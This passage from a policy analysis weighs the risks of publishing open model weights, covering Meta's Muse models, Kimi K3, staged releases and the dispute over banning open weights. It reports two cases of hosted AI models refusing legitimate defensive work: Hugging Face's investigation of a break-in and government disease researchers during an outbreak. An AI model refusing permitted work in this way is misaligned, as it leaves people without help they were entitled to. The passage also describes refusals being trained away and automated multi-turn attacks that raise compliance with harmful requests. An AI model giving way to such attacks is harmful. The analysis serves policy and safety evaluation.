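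### Would this block useful releases?

Meeting the full standard is expensive, and a strict version could stop almost every release. No developer has yet run a trial of the size described above, and some of the evidence may never be conclusive. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions should be a last resort and need confident evidence. It adds that current rules already favour companies that host their models, because keeping control of their products makes it easier to comply.

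Keeping a model private also has drawbacks, including some for safety. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated a break-in to its own systems, because hosted models flagged its work as an attack and refused to help. A forum post, *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, argues that open-weight models at current levels of ability also reduce the risk of an AI takeover, since they let researchers outside the big companies study how to make AI safe. If so, a developer that counts only the added risk of biological attacks overlooks a safety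 benefit of release.

These are good reasons to limit the standard's scope, but they don't remove the need for it. A developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release. A delay that never ends does real damage, so the developer should say in advance what result would let the release go ahead.

Most open-weight models need far less testing than this. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others, and a small model that sorts emails poses no risk of an epidemic. Tse and colleagues would apply their full framework only to models close to the most capable ones, and accept simpler tests and self-regulation for much less capable models.

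Developers could also share the cost of large trials. If a trial finds little uplift from one altered model, there is less need to repeat it for a weaker model with similar tools. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for research into which evaluations are equally effective, so that regulators can ask for the least burdensome of them. Short tests could come first, with a trial required only for a model that scores above an agreed level.

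That level should be fixed. If the rule covers only models near the frontier, a model that would have needed full testing one year could need only simple checks the next, just because others have overtaken it, even though it would be no less dangerous. Anthropic considered Fable 5 too risky to launch without blocking nearly all biology questions. An open-weight model that could help as much with biology should face the full tests, however far ahead the leading models are by then.

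## How have developers and governments decided on releases so far?

Most developers have decided for themselves which weights to publish and how much testing to do first. European law now requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess the models' risks, but the American government's review is voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models. Meta's decisions in 2026 are especially useful because the company first assessed its Muse models as a hosted product and later published the weights of two of them.

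### Meta's rating of the hosted Muse Spark

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023 and for some time was the best-known American company publishing model weights. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), its commitment to open releases has become less clear over the past year, as it mixed them with private ones. Meta did not publish the weights of the first Muse Spark, launched in April 2026.

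Meta judged that this model probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses that label for a model whose release could substantially contribute to a type of attack the company has described in advance, for example by letting a small group with little training succeed at complex laboratory work. The framework allows the release of such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

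Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how the company thought it had met this condition. The service refuses dangerous requests, detects people who keep trying, and monitors for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. It refused 98% of the dangerous questions in BioTIER, more than any of the three competing models that Meta tested. Meta ran that test on the finished service, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would refuse on its own. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* again rated the model high-risk before safeguards.

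The "moderate or lower" rating applies to the whole service. Meta can't monitor downloaded copies, and anyone who trains away the refusals has roughly the model that Meta rated high. An open release therefore needs a new assessment, based on the model with its refusals trained away.

Even unaltered, Muse Spark complied with 44.6% of a general set of harmful requests when an automated attacker kept adjusting its approach over several messages, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. This weakness matters more on a private machine, where nobody can notice repeated attempts.

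In its framework, Meta recognises most of the problem. For open releases, it promises to consider attackers who can train the model further, and to estimate the most the model could do by training it in dangerous subjects itself. It also promises to update its published report promptly when it opens a model it previously only hosted. If Meta does all this, its tests will resemble OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

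The framework's example of an acceptable refusal rate is less suitable for open weights. In that example, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of BioTIER's questions, and at least 40% when someone uses typical tricks. A model could therefore pass while unsafely answering three out of five questions when those tricks are used. That may be tolerable in a hosted service with other defences. Meta says it may demand more where the risk is greater.

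### Muse Glimmer

In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a good home computer. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces Meta's description of it. Meta considered Glimmer too weak for its framework to apply, but assessed it anyway and rated the model's chemical and biological risk moderate or lower.

The main argument was a comparison with models that people could already download. The table shows Meta's scores for Glimmer, for a Google model of similar size and for Kimi K3. It also includes scores for the April version of Muse Spark, taken from Meta's earlier report.

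| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Problems in virology experiments | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| Laboratory procedures | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

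Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on every test, and Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. But an attacker with a home computer couldn't run Kimi K3 well, so Gemma is the better comparison there, and it beat Glimmer on four of the six tests. Meta also doesn't mention testing an altered Glimmer, which leaves a gap, since further training might improve one model more than another. Still, Meta made the right kind of argument for an open release, because it depends on the model's knowledge and would still be valid if every copy lost its refusals.

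### Muse Spark Open

The same argument is harder to make for Muse Spark Open, the much larger model that Meta released on 15 October. It is apparently version 1.2 of the hosted model, two updates after the version in the table. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has three short paragraphs on safety. In them, Meta says that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, that tests showed "strong safeguards", and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release.

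The only safeguard Meta describes in the announcement is therefore more training of the kind that users can undo. Meta doesn't say there whether it tested an altered version, or what rating the model had before the extra training. For detailed results it refers readers to the model card, a summary published with the weights. It also promised a full evaluation report "soon", but seven weeks later, in early December, it doesn't seem to have published one, and people can already download the weights.

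Meta had also made its plans public well before the release. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about the newer 1.3. The evaluation may still have been serious, but outsiders can judge that only if they see the evidence.

The best defence of the release is probably that Kimi K3 was already available. In the table, K3 beats the April version of Muse Spark on three tests and loses on the other three. Meta's April report also included tests of the practical obstacles that usually stop attackers. On the biological tests, an open model that Meta doesn't name scored 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for Muse Spark. If the October version isn't much stronger, its marginal risk could be small.

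Meta doesn't make this argument in its announcement, and its own framework fits poorly with it. The framework counts an outcome as catastrophic only if attackers couldn't achieve it without general-purpose AI. That baseline excludes existing AI models, so a competitor's release shouldn't by itself lower a model's rating from high risk to moderate. Yet Meta relied on a comparison with current models in the Glimmer assessment. It could reasonably report results against both baselines, but it should explain which one decides the release.

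According to TechCentral.ie, Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, private, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. This policy gives Meta time to see how people misuse a model before it publishes the weights. But a model's rank within one company doesn't measure how dangerous it is, and if Meta's models keep improving, the ones it considers old enough to publish will improve too.

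### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, so the company is partly describing its own conduct.

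The passage gives no dates or results. It doesn't mention whether the partners could alter the weights, or whether any finding would have led Z.ai to cancel the release. The case shows that a company can publish weights in stages, but without those details we can't tell how much safety the stages added. Two weeks of tests with trick prompts would add much less safety than two months in which outsiders tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

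Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 caused far more alarm. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the model's debut as a shock to Silicon Valley, because a model that anyone could download had come close to the best American ones. On Meta's tests of biology knowledge, K3 scored about as well as a model that Meta would not launch without safeguards.

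Moonshot responded publicly to Mindgard's tests, which included a version of K3, by saying that its models usually refuse such requests in internal testing. Like Meta's October announcement, this response covers only unaltered copies. Some of the evidence about what K3 knows comes from Meta and Reflection AI, which both publish competing models. Their scores are useful, but neither company tried to find out how dangerous K3 could become after further training, which is what Moonshot most needed to know before the release.

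### What a developer can do without changing the weights

Z.ai's staged release is one of several measures that do not change the model itself. The measures differ in whom they stop, and most work only temporarily.

While a developer hosts a model and delays publishing the weights, everyone who would need a private copy has to wait, including the most capable attackers. The delay no longer stops anyone once the weights are published, so it is most useful if defenders prepare in the meantime. In computer security, trusted partners can spend a month using the new model to find software flaws and helping companies fix them, which leaves fewer flaws for attackers to exploit when they get the weights. Vaccine makers can do almost nothing in a month, so for biology the main benefit of a staged release is that testers may discover how dangerous the model is while the developer can still withhold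 the weights.

A developer can also give the weights only to approved users. Tse and colleagues suggest this as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness. The approval checks would exclude most of the novices and small groups that worry biosecurity experts, but a well-resourced attacker might still get a copy through a front organisation or steal one from a user with poor security.

The number of approved users matters a great deal. If each has an independent chance *q* of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of *m* users does so is

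1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak within a year is about 5% with 50 users and 63% with 1,000. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A small group of laboratories might keep a dangerous model private for years, but a programme large enough to resemble an open release probably couldn't.

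Licences mainly stop people who have something to lose in court, and will hardly deter someone who uses a model on a private machine to plan an attack. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model. The purpose seems to be commercial, since the rule keeps large hosting companies from profiting freely from Meta's work. But Meta could also use those agreements to require filters and bans for abusive users, which would affect people who rent access because they can't run the model themselves.

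Meta has even less influence over Muse Glimmer, because the company released it under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove altered copies of models. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in September 2025 that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards had appeared within weeks of its release by OpenAI. Removing them would stop casual users who search for a model by name and download the first copy without refusals. It wouldn't stop a skilled developer, who can make such a copy, or anyone who knows where else to look. Removal may work better for the largest models. A file of several terabytes is expensive to store and slow to transfer, so fewer people will offer free copies if the big sites refuse to.

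A hosting site would also have to decide which altered models to remove. Security researchers and police trainers use them too, and an altered model can write rude jokes without being a biological threat. The site could focus on altered versions of models above an agreed level of dangerous ability and leave the thousands of weaker ones up.

None of these measures lets the developer see what people do with their copies. As partial substitutes, Tse and colleagues propose that a developer watch for misuse of similar hosted models and assume that private copies are misused in the same ways, or put a hidden signature in the weights so that investigators can trace an altered copy to its original. They acknowledge that such signatures are harder to preserve once users can change the weights. A signature would at best identify the model, not the person who used it.

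### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 also set off the largest public dispute about open weights so far. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, reports appeared in the days after the model's debut that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July the chip company Nvidia published an open letter urging the US government not to ban open weights. The letter first had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, and soon had 77.

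Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that this left Anthropic the only leading developer to decline. Days earlier, Axios had run a story headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July.

The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. In Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. In the reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and says the company has never asked for a ban. He adds that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about weapons, because the people who want to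 build them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to new threats. They compare open weights with open-source software, which is often secure because many people can find and repair its faults. They also warn that relying on a few private models creates single points of failure, because those models could also be broken into or could fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

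Amodei thinks the reverse is at least as likely. For example, he worries that a sufficiently capable model might let attackers quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. A vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well. A model could help design the vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others.

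Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of example. The letter's argument about defenders concerns computer security, where a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw, and a repair can reach many machines within days. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, which supports this argument. The comparison with open-source software doesn't hold in biology, because finding a weakness in the human immune system doesn't enable anyone to send out a repair quickly.

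Amodei's fear about biology, though, is a forecast about more capable models than those in the Active Site trial, where more than nine in ten novices failed to finish the core tasks with or without a model. Nobody has shown how soon better models will overcome the practical difficulties. The letter's case also has some support in biology that the letter doesn't mention. Claude has blocked government disease researchers during an outbreak, so vetted access to hosted models doesn't yet serve every defender who needs it. A developer could fix that by approving such users faster, without publishing any weights.

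Both sides say they want more testing, but they would use it differently. The companies behind the letter support evaluation and protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Waiting for evidence of real harm may be a sensible way to avoid needless rules when the developer can withdraw the model. With open weights, however, the model is already on thousands of computers by the time the first clear evidence arrives. Amodei has the better argument, provided the tests of open-weight models include altered copies.

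Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when many companies run their own. Microsoft and Dell sell computing power or machines, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and many of the smaller signatories build products on open models and would otherwise have to pay for access to closed ones. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to Claude, and a free model of similar quality threatens that business. Axios notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up protecting the largest companies.

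Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to act against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and the chip ban would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition. His stated reason is the military power of authoritarian governments, which he considers a greater danger than open weights.

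These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't predict the positions very well. Google and OpenAI depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does, but both signed. We also can't tell from either side's interests whether a model like Kimi K3 helps people make weapons.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act treats open models leniently unless they are very powerful. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, but the Act exempts genuinely open-source models from part of this duty. Constantin explains that the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

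As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters in use times the number of training tokens. A model like Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters at a time, would reach the limit at about 40 trillion tokens. A very capable model of this design could therefore fall just below the limit, although the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Muse Spark Open might not qualify for the open-source exemption anyway, because a licence with a revenue limit is hard to describe as open source.

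According to TechCentral.ie, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be several billion dollars, and can require assessments before release. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, but this is of little use once open weights have been released. Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply, but the Act still applies to it. The Act doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is too much for an open release.

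US policy on open weights has gone back and forth. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government not to restrict them for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, so it recommended that officials gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, since studies had found that 2023 models gave no significant benefit in planning attacks.

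The Trump administration encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly to spread American technology abroad. A year later, after the release of Kimi K3, some of its officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Amodei wrote that the administration had also moved towards safety testing before release. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a proposal in the House of Representatives, so it doesn't yet bind any developer.

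An American law would cover only some of the important developers, since Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese. A strict rule for American developers alone would keep their models off the internet while a Chinese model of similar ability stayed available. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too.
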